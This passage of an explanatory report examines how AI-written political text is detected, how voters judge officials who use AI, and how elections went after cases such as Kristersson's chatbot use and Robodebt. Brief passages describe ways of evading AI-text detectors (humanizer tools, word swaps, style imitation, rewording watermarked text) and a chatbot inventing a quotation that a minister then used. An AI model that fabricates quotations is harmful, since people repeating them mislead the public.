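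In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), a study of news texts, participants' political orientation did not predict how well they recognised AI writing. Those who knew more about fake news did better, and accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 texts. Voters may therefore improve with practice, though they seldom learn whether they guessed right. Until they improve, they may give all polished speeches a little less weight, as employers on Freelancer.com did with cover letters.

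### Commercial detectors

The best commercial detectors are far more accurate than ordinary readers. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from news, blogs, novels, résumés and two kinds of review, and on versions of each passage written by four AI models. Pangram wrongly flagged less than 1% of human passages in every category and missed at most 2% of AI passages. GPTZero and Originality.ai made somewhat more errors. RoBERTa, a free program trained on the output of a much older AI model, wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of human passages, depending on the category.

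A detector gives each text a score, and the user chooses how high the score must be before calling the text AI-written. A higher threshold produces fewer false accusations but lets more AI text through. Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution first decide how many false accusations it can accept and then compare how much AI text each detector misses at that level. With false accusations limited to 0.5%, only Pangram still caught nearly all the AI text.

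The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the three commercial detectors. It collected 495 human passages of about 500 words each, by 99 authors. Each of three AI models read five passages by an author and wrote a new piece in the same style, on a subject it chose. Each model also wrote a second piece on the same topic from a plain request of a few words, with no style to imitate.

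| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed, plain request | AI passages missed, imitated style | AI passages missed, imitated scientific style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | Under 1% | 18% | 29% |

Imitation would be especially easy for a politician's office, because years of the politician's speeches are already on the public record. An aide might paste in five of them just to get a draft that sounds like the boss, and could evade detectors without meaning to. The counts for Congress and other legislatures could therefore be too low, mainly because they would miss AI use in the offices that take the most care over style.

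Neither test included parliamentary speeches, and detectors can mistake formal official prose for AI writing. Wheeler (2026) mentions in *Pangram is good* that GPTZero labelled the US Constitution as AI-generated. GPTZero relies partly on how predictable a text's wording is, and a famous document is highly predictable to a model trained on many copies of it. Stock parliamentary phrases are also predictable. Researchers using a detector on a new parliament should therefore first test it on that parliament's records from before ChatGPT, as Suvanto et al. and Allen did.

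### Short, edited and disguised texts

Detectors are less reliable on short texts. On passages of fewer than 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found that GPTZero missed up to 44% of AI-written passages and Pangram up to 22%, depending on the type of text and the AI model, though the highest figures are based on only a few news items. Many written questions and replies to constituents are about that short. This may be why the evidence that AI caused the surge in questions is based on the number of questions rather than on analysis of their wording.

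Mixed authorship is harder to detect. *MixDetect* (2026) explains that conventional detectors, which aim to separate human from AI text, can't reliably recognise a human draft that AI has partly edited or measure how much the AI changed. Newer detectors add a category for mixed texts, but most still give one label or score to the whole document. Mixed texts are probably common in politics. The Canadian MP Luc Berthold told The Canadian Press that he uses AI for research and that if a sentence is really good, he will probably use it. No detector would detect one such sentence in a twenty-minute speech.

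Suvanto and colleagues tried to disguise a paragraph that their classifier had correctly flagged with a total of 13.6. Changing "United Kingdom" to "UK" reduced the total to 8.8, and replacing several other words reduced it to 2.9, still above the threshold of zero. An online tool that promises to make AI text sound human changed almost nothing. Gemini got the total just below zero, but only by restructuring the paragraph and making it much shorter. In Jabarian and Imas's tests, another tool for making AI text sound human, StealthGPT, fooled GPTZero about half the time or more in most categories, but Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages.

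Watermarks could make detection easier. The company that runs an AI model can have it slightly favour certain words in a pattern that readers don't notice but a program can find. Unlike ordinary detection, this requires the company's cooperation. Watermarks would mainly identify offices that weren't trying to hide their use of AI, because an office that wanted to hide it could choose a model without a watermark or have another model reword the text.

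### False accusations

A detector accurate enough to count AI texts may not be accurate enough to justify accusing a person of using AI. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.5% of human texts and catches 90% of AI texts. If AI wrote 26% of a set of documents, fewer than 2% of the flags would be false. If AI wrote only 3%, about 15% of the flags would be false. An accusation based on a flag would thus be much weaker for a floor speech in Congress than for an extension of remarks.

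An opponent can also choose which detector to use. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports that in a test by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, some detectors identified every human text correctly and others got every one wrong. A campaign could run a rival's speeches through a dozen detectors and publish the worst result, and few voters could judge whether it was sound.

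Suvanto and colleagues cite research on students and scholars in which false accusations damaged careers and caused severe stress. Some of that research suggests that detectors are biased against second-language speakers and neurodivergent writers. A councillor who learned English as an adult might therefore face more suspicion than a colleague, which would be unfair to her and misleading for voters. Suvanto and colleagues argue for transparent classifiers partly because they let an accused person see which words counted against him. This would explain the accusation, but he would still need drafts, notes or a witness to refute it.

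### What the wording can't show

Even a perfect detector would show only that an AI system had produced the words. Voters care about whether the official, an aide or nobody had thought the matter through, and a detector can't show that. In Suvanto and colleagues' study, for example, every AI text in the training examples expresses points that people had made, because the AI models worked from summaries of human texts. A minister's text could be flagged whether the minister spent a week on the decision and dictated five points to an AI system, or gave it only a topic and never read the result.

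It can also be unclear whose conduct a flag reflects. Allen says The Economist approached an MP whose speeches Pangram had flagged. The MP denied using AI, and said that he and his parliamentary assistant had a running joke about a writing style that resembled AI's. Allen found this unconvincing, but the detector may have been wrong, or the assistant may have used AI without telling the MP. If the assistant did, the accusation that the MP himself used AI would be wrong, but voters could still learn something from the flag about how closely he supervises his office, which they might reasonably want to know.

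AI can also shape a decision without leaving a trace in the text. A mayor might ask a chatbot which of two neighbourhoods should lose its library, follow the answer and write the announcement himself. Detectors would correctly classify the announcement as human-written. This use of AI matters far more for judging his values and ability than an AI-written tribute to the fire chief, but counts of AI text would include only the tribute.

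### Other ways of finding out

Some politicians reveal that they use AI. In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance on water meters that ChatGPT had written. Schneier, in *AI-Generated Law*, describes it as the first enacted law known to have been written by AI, and argues that the councillor behind it, Ramiro Rosário, should have disclosed this before the vote. Since then, politicians seeking attention have promoted other bills as the work of AI. Politicians who volunteer this information are probably those who expect to gain from it.

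Insiders are another source of evidence. In *The silent coup*, Dunn (2026) reports that British officials told him an act of parliament contains text written by a language model. They had joked privately that they beat the United Arab Emirates to the first AI-written law, but decided not to make the AI use public. A detector would have had little chance of finding a few such lines in a long statute.

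People sometimes discover AI use by accident. *The Slop Gap* (Davey, 2026) recounts that in late 2026 the prime minister's office had to issue a statement after a photographer caught a special adviser using ChatGPT to edit a speech. Reader, the MP who plays ChatGPT bingo, made headlines when somebody on a train saw him using ChatGPT for casework. He defended this by citing the more than 500 emails he receives each week. Such cases show who was using AI and for what, but they depend on luck and don't show how common the practice is.

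Requests for official records can reveal what an official asked an AI and what the AI advised, which no detector can recover from a finished text. In March 2025, New Scientist published ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, which it had obtained under freedom of information law. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. Such logs could also show whether he questioned an answer or accepted it, but not what he did with it afterwards.

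This route works only if the official used an account whose records somebody kept and can find. A chatbot on a private phone may leave no records that anyone can obtain. The route also covers ministers and government departments better than legislators. Britain's Freedom of Information Act does not apply to individual MPs, and the American equivalent does not apply to Congress, so the route is mostly unavailable for the members whose speeches researchers have studied most closely.

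## How people judge officials who use AI: surveys and experiments

The wording of a speech or letter rarely proves that AI wrote it, so voters mainly learn that an official used AI when the official admits it or someone else reveals it. Their reaction affects whether officials use AI and whether they disclose it.

### What people say they would think

In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) asked 2,505 American adults to imagine liking a speech by a candidate for office in their area, then finding out that the candidate "used artificial intelligence (AI) to write their speech". 71% said they would feel less favourable toward the candidate, 3% said they would feel more favourable, and 25% said their view would not change.

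The survey's other scenarios all drew less negative reactions. Of the respondents, 56% would feel less confident about what they had learned from a news article if AI turned out to have written it, 45% would feel worse about a doctor's advice if AI had recommended the promising treatment, and 38% would like a song less if AI had created it. This ordering makes sense if people value a speech partly as evidence of what the candidate can do, which is lost when AI writes it. Whether a treatment works doesn't depend on who thought of it.

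The 71% may therefore overstate how much AI use would hurt a candidate. Suppose a voter thinks there is a one-in-two chance that a candidate is competent, and a good speech raises her estimate to two in three. When she learns that AI wrote the speech, she returns to one in two. She would truthfully tell a pollster that she views him less favourably, even though her opinion of him is no lower than it was before the speech. Pew's question can't distinguish this correction from a real penalty. Her answer may also partly reflect annoyance at having been misled, because she learns about the AI only after the speech.

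Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) reports a milder reaction. In May 2026, the polling company asked 1,000 American adults what they would do if they discovered that a campaign had used AI to write materials such as websites, advertising and scripts for canvassers. About 45% said they would be less likely to support the candidate, 11% more likely, and 44% neither. Unlike Pew, Verasight asked about support rather than favourability, and about routine campaign materials rather than the candidate's own speech, so the results don't show that Americans had become more tolerant since Pew's survey.

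In the same survey, 74% said a campaign should always have to disclose that it used AI to write, edit or generate messages, and fewer than 4% opposed any such requirement. Only 45% would hold AI use against the candidate, so at least 29% want it always disclosed but would not penalize the candidate for it.

People object more to AI making political decisions than to AI helping politicians make them. *Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) reports a November 2024 survey of 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan. Respondents rated their support, from 1 (do not support at all) to 5 (support completely), for AI that helps parliamentarians make better decisions and for "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians". British respondents averaged 2.12 for AI assistance and 1.40 for AI decision-making, while Japanese respondents averaged 2.48 and 2.21. Almost half the British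 sample gave even AI assistance the lowest score. British graduates supported AI assistance more than other British respondents did, but supported AI decision-making less.

Whether people accept AI in government also depends on the kind of decision. In Pew's survey, 60% said AI should play no role in decisions about how to govern the country, but only 15% said the same about searching for fraud in claims for government benefits. Respondents seem most reluctant to delegate choices that depend on values, and voters learn the most about an official from those choices.

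### What people prefer when they don't know

People often like AI's work better when they don't know that AI produced it. For *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (2026), Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues took 520 answers from *Question Time*, a BBC programme on which politicians and other public figures answer audience questions. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo each question and the opening paragraph of the speaker's Wikipedia article, and told it to answer as that person in about 200 words. In June 2024, 948 British adults rated real and imitated answers without knowing that AI had written any of them.

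Participants who saw one answer at a time rated the imitations as more authentic, relevant and coherent. The table shows the size of the difference on a scale where 0 means no overall preference and 1 means every difference favours the AI.

| Quality | One answer at a time | Both answers side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Relevant | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Coherent | 0.84 | 0.87 |

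The comparison favoured the AI because the panellists spoke live on television, whereas the AI composed text. A politician's prepared speech would probably have done better against the imitation. Also, only half of the panellists were politicians.

Participants had some sense of what each panellist would say. They found a real answer less authentic when Herbold and colleagues attributed it to a different panellist chosen at random. But they did not notice when the AI gave a plausible answer that the speaker had not given. They judged about half of the imitations to differ in content from the real answers. Herbold and colleagues examined 50 of those pairs and found that the two answers took different positions in 13 (26%), which suggests that about 13% of all the imitations took a different position from the real answer.

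In another 14 of the 50 pairs, the AI answered the question and the panellist didn't, while the reverse happened only twice. This helps explain why the imitations seemed more relevant, but it is a problem for voters who want to know an official's values. A minister who dodges a question about housing shows that he doesn't want to commit. If his office publishes an AI answer instead, voters get a clear position that he may never have considered.

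### Replies to constituents

The best-known experiments on AI in an elected official's office date from just before and after ChatGPT's release. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* (2023) describes two of them, by Sarah Kreps and Maurice Jakesch of Cornell University. Participants read a legislator's replies to a constituent and rated whether "the legislator can be trusted". Some replies were form letters, a person wrote others, and AI produced the rest with varying amounts of human involvement. Only some participants learned which replies AI had drafted.

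Form letters did badly, and replies written with AI's help earned significantly more trust, especially when a person had been involved. The comparison is fair for a busy office, which may have no time to write anything better than a form letter. A second experiment tested reactions to poor AI replies, since the models of the time often wrote irrelevant or repetitive text. *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (Fu, Newman and colleagues, 2023) reports that such replies could damage trust in the representative.

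Fu and colleagues asked 120 Americans to act as legislative staff and answer three emails from constituents. Those who wrote without AI took 16.4 minutes on average, and those who could get a full draft from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, took 8.5. About three-quarters of the text in the second group's replies came from the AI, and they sent the draft unchanged in a quarter of cases. Other people still rated this group's replies as more helpful.

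A constituent may therefore trust her representative more after getting a letter that took his office half as long to write. But better letters may not satisfy people who want their representative to listen. In written testimony to Congress, the political scientist Neblo (2025) listed automated responses, along with newsletters and social media posts, among the main forms of outreach that leave constituents dissatisfied.

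### Judging the text and judging the author

People who learn that AI wrote a text often think less of its author without thinking less of the text. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reviews research on this, including a study by Rae. Readers in that study trusted the quality of a text just as much when a label said its creator had used AI, but they saw the creator as less qualified and less hard-working. Models of effort and competence predict this response, because readers learn less about the author from an equally good text when AI was used.

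The same review describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, in which people and organisations that disclosed their use of AI lost trust because others saw it as less legitimate. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* adds that the loss occurred whether or not participants had already suspected AI use. An official who admits using AI may therefore lose trust even if voters had already guessed.

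Disclosing AI use seems to damage people's reputations much more than it weakens their arguments. For *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants saw a label attributing the message to an expert AI model, some saw one attributing it to a human policy expert, and others saw no label. The messages moved support by nearly 10 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made no significant difference compared with the human label (−1.0 point, 95% confidence interval −2.9 to 0.8) or with no label (0.1 points, −1.7 to 2.0), although 92% of those who saw a label believed it.

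The experiment used little-discussed policies on which people had weak opinions, and the messages carried no politician's name. It therefore shows that people can accept an argument from a machine, but not what they would think of an official who presented that argument as his own. He might persuade them to support his bill and still get less credit for it.

Labels matter more for pictures than for written arguments, because a photograph persuades people who think a camera recorded the event, while an argument can be sound whoever wrote it. In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that putting warning labels on AI-made images lowered belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations.

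### Campaigns and government departments

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, tested how 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the UK reacted to a campaign that uses AI. Each participant named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that held the opposite view and wanted to talk to people about the issue through either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot. The campaign's stated aim was to inform people in half of the descriptions and to persuade them in the other half.

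On a seven-point scale, participants rated the outreach less acceptable when it used AI, by 0.58 points in the United States and 0.55 in the UK. Their opinions of the organisation behind the campaign also fell, by 0.55 and 0.48 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations in both countries. This drop was somewhat larger than the one caused by openly trying to persuade people. Participants had not read any message, so they were reacting to the practice itself rather than giving less credit for something AI had written. Many agreed that campaigns should not operate this way.

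But AI had no detectable effect on people's willingness to take part in the conversation. UK participants who usually avoid talking about politics even reacted relatively well to the chatbot on this question. So disapproval of a practice is a poor predictor of what people will do when they encounter it.

People can also welcome the results of AI in government while feeling uneasy about it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) showed about 1,200 British participants descriptions of how government handles taxes, welfare claims and the risk assessments behind bail decisions. Some descriptions had people doing the work, while others had AI doing it and bringing benefits such as greater efficiency. The rest described the AI and its benefits but added a warning that government might become dependent on it, that people might be unable to challenge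 its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

When the description of AI use mentioned only benefits, trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71. The feeling of having lost control over government decisions also rose, by 0.36 points from an average of 4.14 out of 7. Adding any of the warnings raised the feeling of lost control to about 5.4 and lowered trust below its level for human officials. The descriptions of human work did not mention similar benefits, so the gain in trust may reflect the promise of better service more than any liking for AI.

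One statement used to measure loss of control was that "anonymous forces beyond my control" make the decisions that affect the respondent's life. A voter who believes such forces decided her welfare claim may see little point in holding the mayor responsible for the decision.

### Who gets the blame

People can escape some of the blame for an unpopular decision by delegating it. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher had groups of four people divide money in a laboratory. One person could choose an equal split, choose a split that favoured himself and a second person over the other two, or let the second person decide. The losers could then pay to punish the others. They mostly punished whoever had made the unfair choice, so the first person was punished much less if he delegated, even though he gained just as much from the unfair split.

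Delegating to a machine may protect officials from blame even better than delegating to a person. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), Feier, Gogoll and Uhl found that people who delegated a harmful decision avoided punishment more easily if they delegated it to a machine. Punishing a machine is pointless because it has no money to lose, so some of the blame falls on no one.

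Public officials may find it hard to escape blame by following an algorithm's advice. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (2024), Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy asked Americans about judges who had followed or rejected such advice. Respondents did not generally blame a judge less for following the advice or more for rejecting it, and advice from an algorithm made no more difference than advice from other sources. But respondents who thought a judge was abdicating his responsibility by agreeing with the algorithm blamed him more.

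Bartling and Fischbacher's participants handed over the whole decision, while the judges received advice and still had to rule. A mayor who signs each eviction after reading an AI recommendation is more like the judges, and one who lets software issue the notices is more like the laboratory participants. Voters could also blame the second mayor for choosing the software, but only if they knew he had chosen it.

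Even a partial shift of blame could affect how carefully an official supervises an AI system. Suppose he would lose 10 points of support over wrongful evictions if voters held him fully responsible, and he considers the effort of preventing them as bad as losing 8 points. He would make the effort. If he could blame the software for half of the damage, he would lose only 5 points, so he would let the errors happen.

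### From disapproval to votes

In surveys, people often disapprove of AI in campaigns without turning against the party that uses it. For *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2025), Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke asked 1,199 Americans in April 2024 about 15 uses of AI. Using it to write campaign material worried 63% of those who rated that use, and 55% thought it violated the norms of campaigning. The figures were only somewhat higher for fake videos attacking an opponent, at 72% and 68%.

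Jungherr and colleagues then told Democrats, Republicans and independents, nearly 1,500 of each, that candidates from one of the main parties had used AI to deceive voters. Participants disapproved, even when the candidates came from their own party, but no group significantly lowered its opinion of the party responsible. Statistical tests also ruled out a substantial fall. If deceiving voters with AI has so little effect on opinions of a party, an AI-drafted speech should have even less. But opinions of an individual candidate might fall further, because people have known the parties for decades and one more piece of news does little to change their view of them.

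Most of the other studies leave out party. The candidate in Pew's survey has no party, record or opponent, so respondents have little to judge him on except his use of AI. In a real election, a voter who dislikes speeches written with AI may dislike the other party's tax plans much more. Both candidates may also use AI, in which case she gains nothing by rejecting one of them for it.

Wuttke and colleagues also made sure that participants paid attention by keeping them on each description for at least 30 seconds, while many voters would never hear that their representative had used AI. The penalty for AI use could therefore be smaller outside surveys, as the penalty for corruption was in Incerti's comparison. The 71% and 45% in the American surveys are better evidence of what people consider proper than of how many votes a candidate would lose.

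### Why officials gain by hiding it

Officials may avoid admitting AI use even if the penalty for admitting it is small, because hiding it is easy. Suppose an official would lose 2 points of the vote by admitting AI use and 6 if he hid it and was exposed. He does better by keeping quiet as long as the chance of exposure is below one in three. Many officials could reasonably expect a lower chance than that, since AI detectors miss some texts and officials can dispute their results.

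*The disclosure dilemma (2025)* found a similar trade-off in an experiment with 1,500 participants on public health messages. When the source disclosed at the start that AI had written a message, people found the message less credible and retained 17% less information, but they did not lose confidence in the institution. When they learned about the AI only afterwards, they trusted the source much less. Being found out is therefore a greater risk to an official's reputation than disclosing AI use at the start. But participants who were not told about the AI did not suspect it in professionally written messages, so a careful office might never be found out.

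Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports research in which viewers became more sceptical of a campaign advertisement when it carried an AI disclaimer, even if it contained no AI-generated content. The research came from the foundation of an American association of political consultants, who have an interest in lighter rules, but the result agrees with the academic experiments on disclosure.

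In theory, voters could identify officials who rely on AI by their silence about it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that a seller who can prove the quality of his goods will often reveal it, because buyers take silence as a bad sign. Suppose five officials let AI write 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of their speeches, and voters prefer less AI. If all five say nothing, voters assume the average, 50%. The officials at 0% and 25% then gain by proving how little they use. Voters now assume an average of 75% for the remaining three, so the official at 50% comes forward as well. The average for the last two is 87.5%, so the official at 75% also discloses. Only the official at 100% stays silent, and voters can infer that AI writes all of that official's speeches.

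This process depends on proof, and an official who writes his own speeches has no proof that he does. An official who wrote none of his could make the same claim. Drafts and notes help only a little, because an AI system can produce those too. If the official at 0% can't credibly show that he used no AI, the others don't have to disclose how much they used.

Voters would also have to be suspicious when officials don't say whether they used AI, and to distinguish light use from heavy use. Neither seems likely at present. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, AI had written every message, but only 31% of the people who saw no label thought so. Another 39% thought a person had written it, and the rest were unsure. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) found an "AI penalty" for communication that AI had only assisted with as well as for communication it had created entirely. An official who used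 AI to tidy up two paragraphs may therefore fear that voters will ignore how little he used it.

Voters who punish officials for admitting AI use may end up with less honest officials. Suppose 60 of 100 officials use AI and 15 of them admit it. The 85 who say nothing include 45 who are hiding their use. If voters replace one of the 15 with a randomly chosen official from the 85, they have a 53% chance of getting someone who uses AI and hides it.

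## What elections have done after AI use or automated failures became known

Few officials have faced voters after their use of AI became known. The most prominent is Ulf Kristersson, who became prime minister of Sweden in 2022. In August 2025 he told a business newspaper that he regularly consulted ChatGPT and similar tools for a second opinion. Governments have used simpler automated systems for much longer, and some failed badly enough to become election issues.

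### A prime minister's second opinion

Kristersson's remark drew immediate criticism. UNN's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT* takes its title from a comment by Virginia Dignum, who studies AI at Umeå University, and reports his spokesperson's assurance that he did not give the tools sensitive information. He was clearly responsible for the habit, since he had described it himself, but it was less clear what it implied about him. A leader who asks a chatbot for the best objections to his plan may be unusually careful, while one who asks it what to do may be careless. Voters never learned which decisions he had discussed with a chatbot or whether he had changed his mind about any of them.

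Swedish voters had 13 months to consider it, and several other incidents reminded them of it. Deputy prime minister Ebba Busch, who leads the Christian Democrats, used a quotation invented by ChatGPT in a major speech and attributed it to the journalist Elina Pahnke. The OECD's *Swedish Deputy PM Uses AI-Fabricated Quote in Speech, Issues Public Apology* (2025) reports that she apologised. Kristersson's party, the Moderates, offered a campaign tool that made videos of him holding up a sign with any name on it. 404 Media's *Swedish Prime Minister Pulls AI Campaign Tool* recounts that the party withdrew it after people made videos of him asking Adolf Hitler for support.

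The Swedish press reported Suvanto and colleagues' findings on undisclosed AI text in parliamentary motions ten days before the election. Realtid's *Politiker mörkar sin användning av AI* (2026) named none of the members involved. The researchers saw no large differences between parties, so a voter who disliked the practice had no obvious party to switch to.

On 13 September 2026 the four opposition parties won 176 of the 349 seats, and the parties that formed or supported the government won 173. Kristersson then said he would resign, according to ABC News' *Sweden PM Kristersson to resign after opposition wins narrow majority in election* (2026). But his own party, the Moderates, gained 0.8 percentage points on 2022 to reach 19.9%, and Busch's Christian Democrats gained 0.9 points to reach 6.2%, according to *Wahlmonitor* (2026) by the Berlin research institute IEP, with 94% of districts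 counted. The government lost its majority because the Sweden Democrats, the anti-immigration party that supported it without joining it, fell by 3 points.

Even the Moderates' small gain is hard to interpret. Their coalition partner, the Liberals, had seemed likely to fall below the 4% needed to enter parliament. The Liberals won 5.4%, and an exit poll found that about 42% of their voters had chosen the Moderates in 2022. Those who switched made up about 2.3% of all voters, nearly three times the Moderates' net gain. IEP attributes the Liberals' result mainly to tactical voting to preserve the governing alliance.

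There is little sign that Kristersson's use of AI mattered to voters. In an election-day survey of more than 13,000 voters, 53% said health care was very important to their choice of party, 51% said education and 47% said the economy, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Helse viktigst for svenske velgere*. AI did come up in the campaign, but four days before the vote Arpi (2026), in *AI-revolutionen kräver mer än politikersvar*, complained that the debate had soon turned into a dispute about conditions for business. Chalmers' *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* cites a survey in which 88% of Swedish respondents were concerned that false information generated by AI could influence elections, but that is a different concern from a prime minister asking a chatbot for another opinion.

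His AI use may still have had an effect. The right would have kept its majority if two seats, or about 0.6% of the vote, had gone the other way. A reaction that small could have decided the election and still be impossible to find among the other changes. Voters' opinions moved much further after the election, for other reasons. A November poll reported by Karlsson (2026) in *Mätning* put the Moderates at 25.8%, 6 points above their election result, a rise the pollster attributed to the opposition's trouble in forming a government.

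### A speech with the chatbot's remarks left in

Bill Oliver, a Progressive Conservative member of the New Brunswick legislature in Canada, gave much clearer evidence of how he used AI. In a speech on 9 June 2026, he paused and then read out a chatbot's introduction to its redraft: "Here's a more natural, flowing version of that section". L'Écho de Laval (2026) reports that he read out two more such remarks and that nobody else in the chamber appeared to notice.

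The recording spread in late July, after somebody posted it to an online forum about New Brunswick. Some commenters called for Oliver's resignation, and one argued that letting it pass would hold politicians to a lower standard than high-school students, according to Free Press Journal's *Caught On Mic* (2026). The recording made clear that Oliver hadn't checked the text. He admitted that he had used AI and hadn't reread the text carefully enough, but said that its substance reflected his own views.

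Oliver has not faced voters since the speech. New Brunswick's next general election is due by October 2028, more than two years after he gave it, and his party has already changed its leader. By then, his constituents may have forgotten the speech, or his opponents may have reminded them of it.

### Candidates who offered to let AI decide

A few candidates have made delegation to AI their main promise. Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024, promising to let a chatbot called VIC make the decisions and to carry them out himself. OpenAI shut off his access to the technology he had used because its rules barred such campaigning, but he stayed on the ballot. He received 327 votes, or about 3%, in the August primary.

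In the British general election a month earlier, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in the Brighton Pavilion constituency as "AI Steve". His AI system would talk with residents and turn their views into policies, a panel of local people would approve or reject them, and Endacott would vote in Parliament accordingly. AI would therefore have had less power than in Miller's plan. Endacott finished last with 179 votes, or 0.3%, and the Green candidate won with 55%.

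Neither man had held elected office, and independents with one unusual idea normally do badly whatever the idea is, so these results don't measure how much voters dislike AI. A fair comparison would be with similar outsiders who promised something else. The results also vary. In 2018 Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of the Japanese city of Tama, promising AI-led government, and came third with about 4,000 votes, roughly 9%.

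Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer in Japan, proposed a smaller role for AI and did better. When he ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024, he used AI to sort suggestions from the public and an avatar to answer questions, but kept the decisions for himself. He came fifth of 56 candidates with about 155,000 votes (2.3%), and won a seat in the upper house of parliament a year later. This fits the surveys in which people objected less to AI assisting politicians than to AI replacing them, though Anno was also a more serious candidate than Miller or Endacott.

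In all these cases voters heard about the delegation before they voted, but in Albania the announcement came four months after a general election. Prime Minister Edi Rama, whose party had won, announced in September 2025 that an AI system called Diella would serve as minister responsible for public procurement.

### Parents accused of fraud

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits. It made many of them repay everything they had received, often tens of thousands of euros, sometimes because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to choose which applications to check, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The model was only part of the problem, because officials and courts also interpreted the law as requiring full repayment for minor errors.

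In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, civil servants, parliament itself and the administrative courts. Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, but an election was already due in March, and the ministers stayed on as caretakers. Rutte's party came first again with 21.9% of the vote and 34 of the 150 seats, one more than before. The election took place during a pandemic curfew, and many voters cared more about how the government was handling the virus.

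Voters never got to judge some of the politicians most closely involved. Menno Snel, the junior minister in charge of benefits, had resigned in 2019. Lodewijk Asscher, the Labour leader and a former social affairs minister, gave up his candidacy the day before the cabinet fell. Eric Wiebes, who had once held Snel's post, left the government on the day of the fall. The prospect of an election may have hastened these departures, in which case it disciplined politicians in a way that vote totals don't show.

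Voters also did not consistently reward the parties that had exposed the scandal. The Socialist Party, whose member Renske Leijten had done much of the work, fell from 14 seats to nine. The Christian Democrats lost four seats, but their member Pieter Omtzigt, who had investigated the scandal alongside Leijten, received about 342,000 personal votes, more than a third of his party's total. The Dutch ballot lets people vote for one candidate on a party's list, so voters could support Omtzigt without judging the whole party by the scandal. He later founded his own party, which won 20 seats in 2023.

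### Debts that people did not owe

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, used simple arithmetic to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare. It divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she claimed benefits. Averaging gave her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those on benefits, and so produced a debt she didn't owe. The government unlawfully pursued more than 400,000 people, who had to prove that the figures were wrong.

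Journalists and welfare groups began criticizing the scheme in late 2016. Members of an administrative tribunal began ruling individual debts unlawful in 2017, but the rulings remained unpublished. The governing coalition won the election of May 2019 while the scheme was still running. Six months later the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaged income was unlawful, and in 2020 it agreed to refund the money.

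The coalition lost the next election, in May 2022, when its share of first-preference votes fell by 5.7 points. Scott Morrison, the prime minister, had been the minister responsible for Robodebt when it began. But voters in the Australian Election Study, a national survey held after each election, most often named the cost of living as their main concern. They gave Morrison an average rating of 3.8 out of 10, the lowest for any major party leader since the study began in 1987. Robodebt may have contributed to that rating, along with his handling of bushfires, the pandemic and other issues.

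Voters at that point still had no official account of who had done what. The new Labor government set up a royal commission, which reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal" and that Morrison had allowed the cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the finding. By chance, eight days later there was a by-election in the Queensland seat that Stuart Robert, another former minister involved in the scheme, had recently given up. Labor campaigned on Robodebt, but Robert's party held the seat and increased its share of the two-party vote by nearly 3 points. Governments usually lose ground in by-elections, and Robert was not on the ballot, so the result is weak evidence of how he would have done.

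### Exam grades by formula

When the pandemic closed British schools in 2020, exam authorities used formulas to adjust the grades that teachers proposed. In England the formula combined a teacher's ranking of the pupils with the school's past results, so an outstanding pupil could miss out on a top grade if nobody at the school had recently earned one. The formula lowered 39% of the A-level grades teachers submitted. Four days after publishing the results, the government dropped the formula and restored the teachers' grades.

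The error was corrected quickly, but politicians and officials disagreed about who was responsible. Prime minister Boris Johnson blamed a "mutant algorithm". The head of the exams regulator and the education department's top civil servant left their posts within weeks. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, said he had relied on the regulator's assurances and kept his job for another year. The regulator's chairman told a parliamentary committee that it had first advised holding socially distanced exams and that ministers had decided to cancel them. As in the laboratory experiments on blame, ministers and the regulator could each point to a decision the other had made.

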